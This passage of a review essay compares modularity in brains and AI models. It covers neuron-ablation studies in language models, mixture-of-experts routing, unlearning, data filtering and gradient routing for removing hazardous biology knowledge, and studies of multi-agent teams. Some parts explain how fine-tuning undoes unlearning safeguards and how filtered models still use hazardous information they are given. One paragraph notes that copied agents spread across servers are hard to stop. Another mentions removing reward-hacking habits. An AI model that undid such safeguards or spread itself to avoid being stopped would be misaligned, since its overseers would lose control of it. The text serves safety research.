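Other studies weaken both sides' claims. *Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory* examined four sets of scans from more than 2,000 people. Like Molloy's team, it found no link between g and global efficiency, but the regional links did not replicate across the four sets either.

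Ng, Feusner and Hawco (2026), in *Structural and dynamic functional controllability*, examined "modal control", one of the measures behind the whole-brain theory. It is meant to capture a region's ability to push the brain into states that are hard to reach. They found that it predicted intelligence about as well as the total strength of the region's connections, which is a much simpler measure and closely related mathematically. Describing regions as steering the brain may therefore add little to the observation that some regions have stronger connections than others.

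A more serious problem is where children live. Marek (2026), in *Patterns of brain-wide associations reflect socioeconomics*, analysed the same study of 9- and 10-year-olds from which Molloy's team drew its larger sample. Of 649 facts about the children, the economic and social opportunities of their neighbourhood had the strongest link to their brain scans. A model trained on children of all backgrounds predicted the IQ scores of other children with a correlation of 0.30, but the correlation was 0.01 for a model trained only on children in better-off neighbourhoods. Even the models that worked predicted a child's neighbourhood better than the IQ they had been trained to predict.

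Controlling for neighbourhood reduced the correlation between brain activity and IQ from 0.36 to 0.23. That correction might be too strong. If poverty disturbs children's sleep, which changes their brains and lowers their scores, then controlling for neighbourhood removes a real cause. But the drop is still a good reason not to assume that a brain pattern that predicts intelligence is the mechanism that produces it. Replication in adults does not solve the problem, because Marek found that the same models also did badly on adult scans when trained only on better-off children.

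### Modular brains in everyone

Like factor analysis, all these studies look at differences between people, so they can miss whatever every brain has in common. *Intelligence is associated with the modular structure of intrinsic brain networks* (Hilger, Ekman and colleagues, 2017) measured something closer to Simon's near-decomposability. Its measure, Q, is the share of connections that fall within modules minus the share expected by chance. In a network with two equal modules, chance would put half the connections inside them. If the actual share is 80 per cent, Q is 0.8 − 0.5, or 0.3, which is roughly where researchers start to call a network modular.

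All 309 people in the study had a Q above 0.3, with an average of 0.37 and three or four large modules per brain. If the modules were equal in size, about two thirds of the connections would lie inside them and one third would run between them. Brains therefore have modules in this sense, but the modules are far less isolated than Simon's well-insulated rooms.

Hilger and colleagues found no detectable relationship between a person's Q and their IQ, but modules could still matter to intelligence, since every brain in the study had them. IQ was related to how particular regions, many of them frontal and parietal, connected within and between modules. This agrees with Molloy's results on individual regions and with the lesion studies, which also suggest a special role for frontal regions.

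### How far the comparison with AI goes

Brains and neural networks both have parts that nobody designed, and researchers have looked for brain-like specialisation in language models. The brain shows that a generally intelligent system can combine specialised regions with others that serve many kinds of task. In Sprague's cats, removing one part of the brain changed what other parts did, so deleting an unwanted ability from an AI model could also change what the remaining parts do.

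The comparison between brains and AI models fails for undoing changes. A developer can save an exact copy of a model before modifying it and restore that copy later, which no surgeon can do for a patient's brain. The difficulty of restoring an earlier brain is therefore no reason to expect difficulty in restoring an earlier model, although the people who use the model may have changed in the meantime.

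Researchers can also edit a neural network far more precisely than an injury alters a brain. Stroke damage follows the blood vessels rather than the borders between functional networks, which is partly why Cipolotti's team had so few patients without multiple-demand damage. An engineer can choose exactly which artificial neurons to disable. Doctors can briefly anaesthetise one hemisphere, but they cannot remove a hippocampus and run it by itself. Engineers can run many parts of an AI product separately, such as its search tool or a smaller model inside it.

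Copying can make an AI harder to control as well as easier to repair. A program can run on many computers at once, whereas a brain region cannot copy itself into another brain. The brain's specialised parts also all depend on one blood supply, so a person loses consciousness within seconds if their heart stops. AI agents on servers in several countries have no equivalent shared supply whose failure would stop them all.

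## Experiments that disable parts of AI models

The experiments in this section disable groups of neurons or weights inside a single trained model. They test whether training produces specialised parts that nobody designed, and whether such a part can be removed without harming the rest.

### Whether specialised parts form on their own

Training does not always produce specialised parts, even when the task divides into separate pieces. A network can mix its inputs in the early layers and separate the results later, and there are far more ways to do this than to keep everything separate throughout. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025) trained a small network to compute a different function of each of four numbers. Four separate channels would have been enough, but ordinary training produced a network whose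 connections mixed the four computations.

Four channels did form when the researchers added random noise to the neurons, provided that more active neurons got more noise. This kind of noise favours neurons that respond to few inputs. Noise of a constant size did not work, because it impairs a network with mixed channels no more than one with separate channels. Stronger noise made the channels clearer but the answers less accurate. Qian and colleagues got a similar result without noise by penalising neurons that were both highly active and strongly connected to the next layer.

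Penalising connections alone can also make parts of a network specialise. In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained a network on five arithmetic rules, including a + b, ab and a(a + b), with a penalty that pushed unneeded connections towards zero. For each rule, they then kept the weights that mattered most to it and switched off the rest. The remaining network could still apply that rule but did worse at the other four. In the deepest hidden layer, a score for how far the weights' influence was concentrated on single rules was 0.88 with a strong penalty and 0.28 without one. The rules still largely shared the first layer.

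These networks are tiny and their tasks are artificial, so they are a poor guide to large language models. But they show that specialisation depends on training pressures, and that one network can have both shared and specialised layers.

### The neurons behind 46 tasks

Large language models seem to develop specialised parts without anyone adding a penalty to encourage it. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied six models with between 24 billion and 123 billion weights, using 46 tasks in four domains. Eight tasks tested language (grammar, word forms and word meanings). Twenty tested formal reasoning, such as arithmetic, logic and predicting the output of computer code. Nine tested physical reasoning, such as whether an object will float, and nine tested social reasoning, such as how someone feels after an event. Each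 domain corresponds to a network in the human brain, although neuroscientists have not scanned people doing many of these tasks.

Every task used pairs of prompts that differed in a detail that changed the right answer. For example, "132 − 129 =" became "130 − 129 =", and a question about how Ali feels after winning a competition became one about how he feels after losing it. The rest of the prompt was nearly always the same, so any neuron that behaved differently between the two prompts was probably responding to that detail.

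The most direct way to find the important neurons would be to replace one neuron's output with its output from the other version of the prompt, see how much the answer changes, and repeat this for every neuron. But the models have 1.3 million to 2.5 million neurons of the kind that Han and colleagues examined. They therefore used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of all the replacements together:

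importance = (output on original prompt − output on alternative prompt) × effect on the answer of one extra unit of output

Suppose the original sentence begins "The keys", so the verb should be "are", and the alternative begins "The key". One neuron outputs 5 for the plural and 1 for the singular, and each extra unit of its output raises the model's preference for "are" by 0.2. Its importance is (5 − 1) × 0.2, or 0.8. Another neuron produces the same outputs, but they don't affect the choice of verb, so its importance is 0. To score highly, a neuron's output must differ between the two sentences and affect the choice of verb. The method is approximate, because it assumes that the effect is proportional to the change in output, even when the change is large.

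For each task, the researchers selected the most important 0.1 per cent of neurons. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons selected for both, divided by the number selected for at least one. This overlap averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. When they sorted the tasks into four groups by overlap alone, the groups closely matched the four domains.

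If each task has 2,000 selected neurons out of 2 million, those percentages mean that two tasks share about 460 neurons if they are in the same domain and about 120 if they are not. Two random selections of 2,000 would share about two neurons. The models therefore have specialised neurons, but they also seem to have others that help with very different kinds of task.

### Disabling one domain at a time

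Attribution patching only predicts which neurons matter, so Han and colleagues tested the predictions by ablating the neurons selected for one task while the model did a different one. They set each neuron to the value it would have had on the alternative prompt, rather than silencing it. In a prompt where Ali won, for example, a few neurons would be given their values from a prompt where he lost.

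Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when both tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

| Source of the disabled neurons | Fall on other tasks in the same domain | Fall on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
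| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Every pair of abilities among language, formal reasoning and physical reasoning showed a double dissociation. Social reasoning showed a similar pattern, but it was not statistically significant.

The researchers also asked one model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. For this demonstration they silenced a much larger group of neurons, the top 5 per cent. Without its language neurons, the model got the physics right but made grammar and spelling mistakes. Without its physical reasoning neurons, it wrote fluent sentences that were wrong about rubber bands.

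Han and colleagues matched formal reasoning to the brain's multiple-demand network, which is active during difficult tasks of many kinds. In the models, by contrast, disabling the neurons for formal reasoning had little effect on answers to physical or social questions. These neurons seem specialised for arithmetic and logic rather than general problem-solving, although the physical and social questions may have been too easy to require general problem-solving.

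Since tasks in the same domain often use similar words, the neurons might be responding to vocabulary. To check this, the researchers ran the overlap analysis on GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million weights. GPT-2 got both versions of a pair right 77 per cent of the time in the language tasks, but only 3 to 9 per cent of the time in formal, physical and social reasoning. Those reasoning scores were below the 25 per cent expected from guessing because GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer to both versions. The analysis separated its language neurons from the rest, but did not find separate groups for the three kinds of reasoning.

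The GPT-2 result shows that the prompts and the method do not produce the four groups in every model. It is weaker evidence that the groups depend on the ability to reason, because the method looks for neurons that help a model tell two prompts apart, and GPT-2 mostly failed to tell them apart, so there was little to find. In a more persuasive check, Han and colleagues used four measures of similarity to try to recover the four domains from the wording and meaning of the prompts alone. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, the best measure scored 0.39, compared with 0.78 for the neurons.

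The damage depends heavily on the kind of ablation. In one model with 32 billion weights, giving the neurons misleading values lowered performance on other formal reasoning tasks by 32.9 points, while setting the neurons to zero lowered it by only 6.2. For physical reasoning, the drops were 14.9 and 3.7 points. The damage was still greater within domains than across them, so the evidence of specialisation holds. But false information from a component can do more harm than no information, and these models mostly worked without those neurons.

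Han and colleagues suggest that specialisation arises because it stops abilities from interfering with one another. To predict the next word of a detective novel, a model may have to follow the grammar, guess at motives and work out a bullet's path at the same time. If the same neurons did all of this, the signals could get mixed up, and training that improved one ability could damage another. Brains might also specialise to save energy, since they use less when only a few neurons are active at once. Language models face no such pressure, so saving energy cannot be the only reason. The interference theory is plausible, but the ablation experiments did not test it.

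### Earlier studies with mixed results

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, looked for similar parts and failed to find them. They borrowed a method from brain imaging called a localiser, which compares activity during two tasks that differ in only one respect. They compared ten stories about people with false beliefs with ten about photographs that had become misleading to find units for social reasoning, and hard sums with easy ones to find units for mathematics. They then set to zero the 1 per cent of units whose activity differed most.

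Across 16 models, disabling these units did no more harm than disabling random or barely active ones. On one mathematics benchmark, disabling the least active units did significantly more harm than disabling the selected ones. The units the researchers selected for mathematics affected social reasoning more than the units they selected for social reasoning.

Differences in method may explain much of the conflict between Jamaa and colleagues' results and those of Han and colleagues. A localiser finds units that respond to a subject, but a unit can respond strongly without influencing the answer. Attribution patching excludes such units. Jamaa and colleagues also used few examples, looked only at the output of each layer, and silenced units instead of giving them misleading values. Their failure is therefore weak evidence that specialised parts do not exist, and better evidence that researchers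 can easily choose the wrong units. Anyone who tries to remove a dangerous ability by finding where it is active could make the same mistake.

A later study had more success with localisers, but found that two abilities shared the same parts. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use the same parts to reason about other people's minds and to work out what a speaker means, for example when someone is being ironic. The researchers prepared 1,400 short texts for the localisers and, in 20 models, disabled the units the localisers selected. Performance on both kinds of task fell slightly more than when they disabled an equal number of control units.

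The evidence is suggestive but not strong. As the researchers had predicted, performance on tests of grammar and simple inference did not clearly decline, but they could not show that understanding of speakers declined more. Only three of their eight localisers clearly did more harm than the controls. They also found a correlation of 0.68 between reasoning about minds and understanding speakers across 48 models, but correlations of that size are ordinary between AI benchmarks, even on unrelated subjects. More usefully, a model's score on reasoning about minds predicted its understanding of speakers better than its general language score did.

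This result is compatible with that of Han and colleagues, whose language tasks covered grammar and vocabulary but not irony or hints. A model could have separate neurons for grammar and still use one set for everything to do with other minds. Some of that set may not be specifically social, because when Tsvilodub and colleagues disabled it, models also became worse at keeping track of objects as they moved. A component that tracks where things are would be useful for false-belief stories, chess games and recipes, so it would count as domain-general.

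### When no single neuron is specialised

All these experiments disabled individual neurons or units. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) argues that this approach can miss separate functions that are spread across the same neurons.

A network can use the same two neurons for two different tasks. Suppose the correct signal is 3 for task A and 1 for task B. Neuron 1 outputs the sum of the two signals, 4, and neuron 2 outputs their difference, 2. Later layers recover the signal for A by averaging the two outputs, and the signal for B by halving the difference between them.

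| Intervention | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Signal for A (average) | Signal for B (half the difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Silence neuron 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Silence neuron 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Remove the average | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove the difference | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Silencing either neuron corrupts both signals, so a researcher who tested neurons one at a time would conclude that the network has no specialised parts. But changing both neurons together can remove either signal completely and leave the other untouched. On a graph with one neuron's output on each axis, the two signals lie along diagonal lines. Each line is called a direction, and a group of directions in a network with thousands of neurons is called a subspace.

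Saha and colleagues looked for separation at three levels. The strictest requires each function to have its own neurons. A looser one allows directions at right angles, as in the two-neuron example. The loosest, which they call linear modularity, allows the directions to meet at other angles. At every level, they used a computer to search for the best division, then tested it by ablation on new examples.

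They studied networks that had learned 11 simple tasks from psychology experiments, and compared two tasks with nothing in common. One was to respond in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and the other was to report which of two stimuli was stronger. They scored each division by how much it harmed the intended task, with a deduction for damage to the other task.

The result depended on the activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's total input into its output. For individual neurons, the score was 0.59 in networks with a rule called softplus and 0.00 in networks with tanh, an S-shaped curve that keeps every output between −1 and 1. The score for the tanh networks rose to 0.37 with directions at right angles and 0.47 with directions at any angle. The tanh networks therefore did have separable functions, although earlier researchers had concluded that such networks were not modular.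 These functions were less cleanly separated than those in the softplus networks.

A weaker test on language models gave similar results. In models with up to 1.5 billion weights, the researchers found that sentences with the same grammar were close together in one subspace, and sentences with the same meaning were close together in another. No way of sorting individual neurons separated grammar from meaning nearly as well. The researchers did not remove either subspace and check what the model could still do, so they have shown only that the information is separable, not that the model uses it separately.

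A flexible enough search might find a division in almost any network. The tests on new examples give some protection against this, and Saha and colleagues also ran control experiments, which they say show that the search reveals existing structure rather than creating it. However, their search needs examples of both functions, so it can separate two abilities that somebody has already thought of but cannot list everything a model can do.

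### Whether "experts" are subject specialists

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of small networks, which their designers call experts, instead of a single large one. In each of these layers, a router chooses a few experts to process each token, which is a word or piece of a word. The router in GPT-5, by contrast, chose between whole models. The main purpose of the design is to save computation. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has about 30 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion for each token.

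Training leaves the router free to divide the work in any way that helps, so an "expert" need not specialise in a subject such as chemistry or law. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) examines Qwen3-30B-A3B and a smaller model, OLMoE, and finds a "standing committee" of experts that are active whatever the subject. The router sends words that introduce a problem, such as "Which", "What" and "Suppose", to the same few experts as common words such as "the" and "in". It spreads chemical symbols, biomedical identifiers and financial jargon across many others, depending on the context.

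That account of the committee's role comes from a case study of selected words, not from ablation, so it shows which experts process which tokens but not what would fail if an expert were missing. Still, it makes it unlikely that an engineer could remove knowledge of chemistry from such a model by deleting a chemistry expert, and deleting a member of the committee might impair the model in every domain. The arrangement resembles the mixed view of the mind, in which a few domain-general subsystems work with many specialised ones, except that the model's specialised knowledge is not stored in particular experts.

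Designers can push experts towards clearer roles. Han and colleagues cite research in which training experts to resemble separate brain networks made them easier to interpret and steer without weakening their reasoning. It therefore seems that engineers have to build in any obvious division of labour between experts.

### Suppressing an ability after training

Developers may want to remove some of a model's knowledge, such as facts that could help someone make a biological weapon. Methods that try to remove knowledge from a finished model are called unlearning. In a method called circuit breaking, engineers train small additions to the model on two collections of text. The additions scramble the model's internal activity when it processes text about the unwanted subject, and leave that activity unchanged otherwise.

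This works well at first. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested their model with questions about harmless biology related to biological weapons. Circuit breaking greatly reduced the number of questions the model could answer and had only minor effects on its general abilities.

But further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, which did not target the forbidden subject, soon restored the model's knowledge of it. A company that adapts a model to its own documents might therefore undo the safeguard without meaning to. The knowledge probably returns because unlearning leaves most of it in place and only teaches the model not to use it. O'Brien and colleagues quote an earlier description of such changes as a "wrapper" around abilities that are still there.

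It is also difficult to measure whether a model has lost knowledge, because the model can score above chance without it. The questions came from a multiple-choice test with four options, so guessing should score 25 per cent, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the options together.

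### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues instead favour preventing the model from learning the subject at all. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training stage. The strictest version of the filter removed all flagged documents. Another version used a small AI model to review those flagged in the final stage of training, and restored the ones that looked harmless. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training.

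The filtered models did no better than chance on the version of the test without visible options, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. Further training on ordinary text had no effect on the removal. It also held up under 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text on the forbidden subject, over ten times as much as circuit breaking could withstand.

Filtering still has drawbacks. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when O'Brien and colleagues' reviewing model was set to catch 98 per cent of the hazardous documents, 56 per cent of what it flagged was harmless. The model being trained can also learn from any hazardous document that the filter misses. Developers have to decide what to exclude before an expensive training run, and would need another run to change their minds.

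A bigger limitation is that a model that lacks a piece of knowledge can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant summary. Circuit breaking protected better against this because it also interfered with how the model handled what it had just read. Combining filtering and circuit breaking gave the best protection overall, but no combination withstood retraining and supplied information together.

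### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Gradient routing instead lets the model learn the subject, but only in weights that its developers can later delete. During training, each piece of text produces a gradient, a list of how much to adjust every weight. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments, so that chosen text can change only chosen weights.

Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking. They reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Training on text labelled as part of that subject changes only the reserved weights. While training on some of the other text, they switch the reserved weights off so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. Text with no reliable label trains the whole network normally. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

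The method works well even when some labels are missing. In one test, the researchers trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After the deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled amount. Training on labelled Spanish makes the reserved weights respond most strongly to unlabelled Spanish too, so they absorb most of what the model learns from it. Less Spanish leaked into the other weights as the researchers increased the size of the model from 8 million to 64 million weights.

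They then tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights that they had trained on English Wikipedia. Afterwards, it predicted biology articles less well than models trained without them, probably because those models could still learn some biology from articles on other subjects. The damage to general knowledge was small, equivalent to wasting 5 or 6 per cent of the training computation. The damage was greater in the related subjects of medicine, chemistry and the environment, where the model did worse than one trained without biology articles, but better than one trained without articles on any of those subjects.

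To test how durable the removal was, Shilov and colleagues retrained each model on biology until it was as good at biology as a model that had never lost that knowledge. The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology.

| Method of removal | Biology text needed to relearn | As a share of the original biology text |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million tokens | 9% |
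| Filtering out biology | 85 million tokens | 62% |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million tokens | 67% |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens | 67% |

After unlearning, the model recovered with about a tenth of the original text, which suggests that it had never really lost the knowledge. After gradient masking, it needed about as much text as a model that had hardly seen any biology. The comparison slightly favours gradient masking, because the procedure left the model a little worse at everything, and a weaker model may also learn more slowly. The models were thousands of times smaller than the largest current ones, and the researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could do anything dangerous.

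*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea by adding several removable modules to each layer, one for each restricted subject, around a core that holds general knowledge. A developer can switch the modules on or off for different users, so that a virologist gets the virology module and the public does not. A single model trained this way roughly matches five separate models trained on filtered data. However, the modules are not completely independent. If training switches on extra modules at random too often, they interfere with the core and make the model worse.

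Gradient routing may work for behaviour as well as knowledge. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards and may pick up bad habits that happen to earn them. A removable set of weights absorbs the unwanted behaviour during training, and the developers then delete those weights. The largest model trained with rewards had 8 billion weights, whereas the first demonstration of this kind used a model with 273,000 weights in a world of 25 squares.

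### From finding a part to taking it out

Han and colleagues' results suggest why finding the neurons for an ability is not enough to remove it. When they set the top 0.1 per cent of neurons to zero, performance on related tasks fell only slightly. Disabling more neurons does more damage, but less selectively. In the same 32-billion-weight model, giving misleading values to the top 5 per cent of neurons lowered scores on other tasks in the same domain by 43 points, but it also lowered scores in other domains by almost 17 points.

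Removing a subspace instead of a set of neurons might reduce this collateral damage, as it did in Saha and colleagues' small networks. But none of these studies removed an ability from a large language model that way and then tested whether further training restored it.

In the removals that lasted best, developers either kept the knowledge out of the model or decided in advance which part of the model would store it, so they did not have to find it in a finished model. Both methods require examples of the unwanted ability that are separate from everything else. Separating them is fairly easy for biology, which has its own articles and vocabulary. It would be much harder for planning or persuasion, which appear in text on almost every subject and which a model also needs for harmless work.

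This evidence partly supports Ruthenis's expectation that a generally intelligent system would work around whatever its developers removed. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had no biology module, but their general ability to read and reason let them use biological information they were given. They could not work out the missing facts for themselves. A more capable model might reconstruct some of those facts from related subjects, but none of these experiments tested a model capable enough to show how many.

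Removing knowledge from a model also does not guarantee that a product using the model will lack it. If a developer deletes a model's knowledge of virology and then connects the model to a search engine, the product may still be able to answer many of the same questions. The developer would have to restrict the search engine as well.

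## Evidence from groups of AI agents

Adding a search engine to a model can give a product knowledge that the model lacks. Some researchers think general intelligence could arise in a similar way, with whole AI agents as the components, each able to do only part of what a person can. In most of the experiments, one research team ran all the agents, which makes the agents parts of one product. Only one study tested agents on a large public network.

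### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Tomašev and colleagues start from the fact that AI abilities are uneven. In December 2025, when they wrote, a model could reason about a hard problem at the level of a doctoral student and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. Agents with different strengths could cover one another's gaps, so a network of them might become generally capable before any single agent did. Eric Drexler had earlier made a similar proposal, that advanced AI would consist of many narrow services.

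They expect specialists mainly because of cost. The most powerful model is too expensive for most jobs, so a firm that wants its invoices sorted will buy something cheaper that does the job well enough. Even if the powerful model became much cheaper, one customised for invoices might still cost slightly less. Agents also specialise because of their scaffolding, the program around a model that supplies its tools and sets the steps it follows. Scaffolding for legal research makes an agent better at that work and may make it worse at other things.

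Specialists can only pool their skills if they can find one another and exchange work. An orchestrator can match each piece of a task to a suitable agent. Shared communication protocols, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent, let agents and tools from different makers connect without custom engineering for every pair. Tomašev and colleagues think these standards may matter as much as the agents' skills. The network will stay sparse if connecting agents remains laborious, but if it becomes almost effortless, the network could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it. A better orchestrator might even make an existing network generally capable suddenly, with no change to the agents. Agents might also buy skills from one another directly, without an orchestrator.

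Tomašev and colleagues say that the four agents in their financial-report example can together analyse a company's finances, which none of them can do alone. But the three agents under the orchestrator differ mainly in their tools, and an engineer could give all of those tools to one agent. The example therefore doesn't show whether dividing the work is any better.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network of agents has reached general intelligence when it routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general. Observers could track the hardest tasks that teams complete, how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities, and whether some agents settle into stable groups that exchange a lot of information. Even so, there may be no clear moment when a network becomes general, because nobody releases a network the way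 a developer releases a single model, with a chance to test it first. The network might also include people, if the agents set the goals and hire humans for narrow jobs. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want controls on how agents trade and connect, as well as tests of each agent.

### Collective intelligence in human groups

Psychologists had already asked whether a group can have an intelligence of its own. In 2010 Anita Woolley and four colleagues gave small groups of people a series of joint tasks, including visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral dilemmas and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor explained about 43 per cent of the variance, much as in individual IQ tests. The researchers called it the c factor, for collective intelligence. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* puts the total at 192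 groups and reports that the factor correlated at 0.52 with how well groups played draughts on a computer, and at 0.28 with how well they did on an architectural design task. The factor correlated only weakly, at 0.15, with the average intelligence of the members. Groups did better when members took more equal turns speaking and were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes.

The 43 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. The first of the two studies gave 40 groups only five tasks, and with so few tasks, modest correlations can produce a high figure, as they could for the mice that took five learning tests. A correlation of about 0.29 between every pair of tasks would give 43 per cent.

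In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) reviewed 19 samples used to test for the factor, seven of them from researchers unconnected with Woolley. All the independent attempts to reproduce the factor failed partly or completely, while all those by Woolley and her collaborators succeeded. A reanalysis of six samples by Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson also concluded that no general factor explained much of the variation across group tasks. The strongest evidence in favour is a later analysis of 1,356 groups by Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others, which found a factor explaining 44 per cent of the variation. However, Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) point out in *High-performing teams* that this analysis included only the team's own studies.

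Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta offered a simpler explanation, that groups are clever mostly because their members are. In their studies, members' average IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. Rowe and colleagues found that performance on separate group tasks had a correlation of only 0.06 with members' IQ, compared with 0.26 for the c factor, but the IQ figure came from only five samples. Earlier, larger reviews had put the IQ correlation at 0.28, which would make IQ about as good a predictor as the c factor.

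Even a well-established c factor would not show that groups can do what their members cannot. It describes differences between groups, so it could exist even if every group did worse than its best member. The people in these groups also already had general intelligence. A test of the patchwork hypothesis has to compare a group with the same members working apart.

### More agents or more attempts

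Most early claims that teams of AI agents outperform single agents rested on an unfair comparison. Five agents that talk for three rounds call the model about 15 times, while a single agent that answers immediately calls it once. Extra attempts improve accuracy even without discussion, because independent answers to the same question can be combined by majority vote.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies to separate these effects. In one of them, by Choi and colleagues, a single attempt was right 67.0 per cent of the time on average, a debate among five agents 71.5 per cent, and a simple vote among five agents that never communicated 74.7 per cent. The debate did better than a single attempt, but the discussion made the answers worse than voting alone. Across the studies that reported both kinds of baseline, teams beat a single quick attempt in 123 comparisons,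 and 53 of those wins disappeared when the single model could vote over several attempts. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this proportion is a poor guide to the field as a whole, but comparing teams only with a single attempt is still a flawed test of discussion.

Discussion can lower accuracy because agents persuade one another of wrong answers as well as right ones. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple model of this. Let p be the share of agents that are currently right, a the chance that a wrong agent switches to the right answer in one round, and b the chance that a right agent switches to a wrong one. The change in each round is

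(1 − p)a − pb

and accuracy moves towards a / (a + b). If a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, that limit is 75 per cent. Agents that start at 50 per cent rise to 60 after one round, while agents that start at 90 per cent fall to 84. The model ignores how many others already agree, which surely matters, but it explains how the same debate could help a weak model and harm a strong one. In an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, debates ended with all five agents agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4 per cent of questions. Five independent attempts did so for 2.4 per cent.

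### Which tasks gain from a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT, is the broadest controlled comparison. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each as a single agent and in four kinds of team. In the first kind, agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs. In the second, an orchestrator directed the agents, in the third they debated as equals, and the fourth combined the two. Every setup had the same tools and the same limit on total steps.

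| Kind of task | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Teams were 0.3 per cent worse than single agents on average, but their results depended greatly on the structure of the task. In financial analysis, one agent could read the news while another read the company's official filings and a third assessed the effect on its operations. A single agent had to go through these in turn and covered each one thinly. In Minecraft, making a wall meant looking up the recipe, placing the stone and then crafting the wall. In a team, one agent looked up the recipe and another checked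 the stock of materials, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything useful, and the messages between agents used up effort needed for planning.

So the example that Tomašev and colleagues chose is the kind of work where teams do best. Two details weaken its support for their argument. The single agent succeeded about a third of the time, so the task was not beyond an individual agent. The teams also had the same step limit as single agents but used between 58 and 515 per cent more tokens across the tasks for which Kim and colleagues report token use, so some of the gain on the financial task may come from extra computation.

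They also propose a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45 per cent of the time. Their six tasks follow it only loosely. The best team still did slightly better than a single agent on office work, where the single agent was well above 45 per cent, while teams gained almost nothing on command-line tasks, where it was below. The tendency is plausible, because a strong agent leaves less to improve and agents in a team still have to coordinate. The strongest models in the study date from 2025, so if the tendency holds, current models should benefit less from working in teams on the same tasks.

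According to one often-repeated figure from the study, teams without any cross-checking "amplified" errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with an orchestrator. These figures measure the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the number of wrong answers. The teams failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of single agents. An orchestrator that checks results does seem to catch some mistakes.

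### When the information is in different places

Tran and Kiela, two researchers at Stanford, argue that under ideal conditions a team can never beat a single agent that has the same material. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, prove it roughly as follows:

1. The last agent in a team answers from messages that other agents wrote using the full material.
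2. A single agent with the full material could write the same messages itself and answer from them in the same way.
3. It would then make the same errors, so the best possible single agent does at least as well as the team.

The proof is sound, but it assumes an agent that makes perfect use of all the information it is given. Real models overlook things in long or cluttered documents, so an agent that sees only a clean summary might do better than one that has to find the facts itself. Tran and Kiela acknowledge this and expect teams to catch up with a single agent when the material is hard to use.

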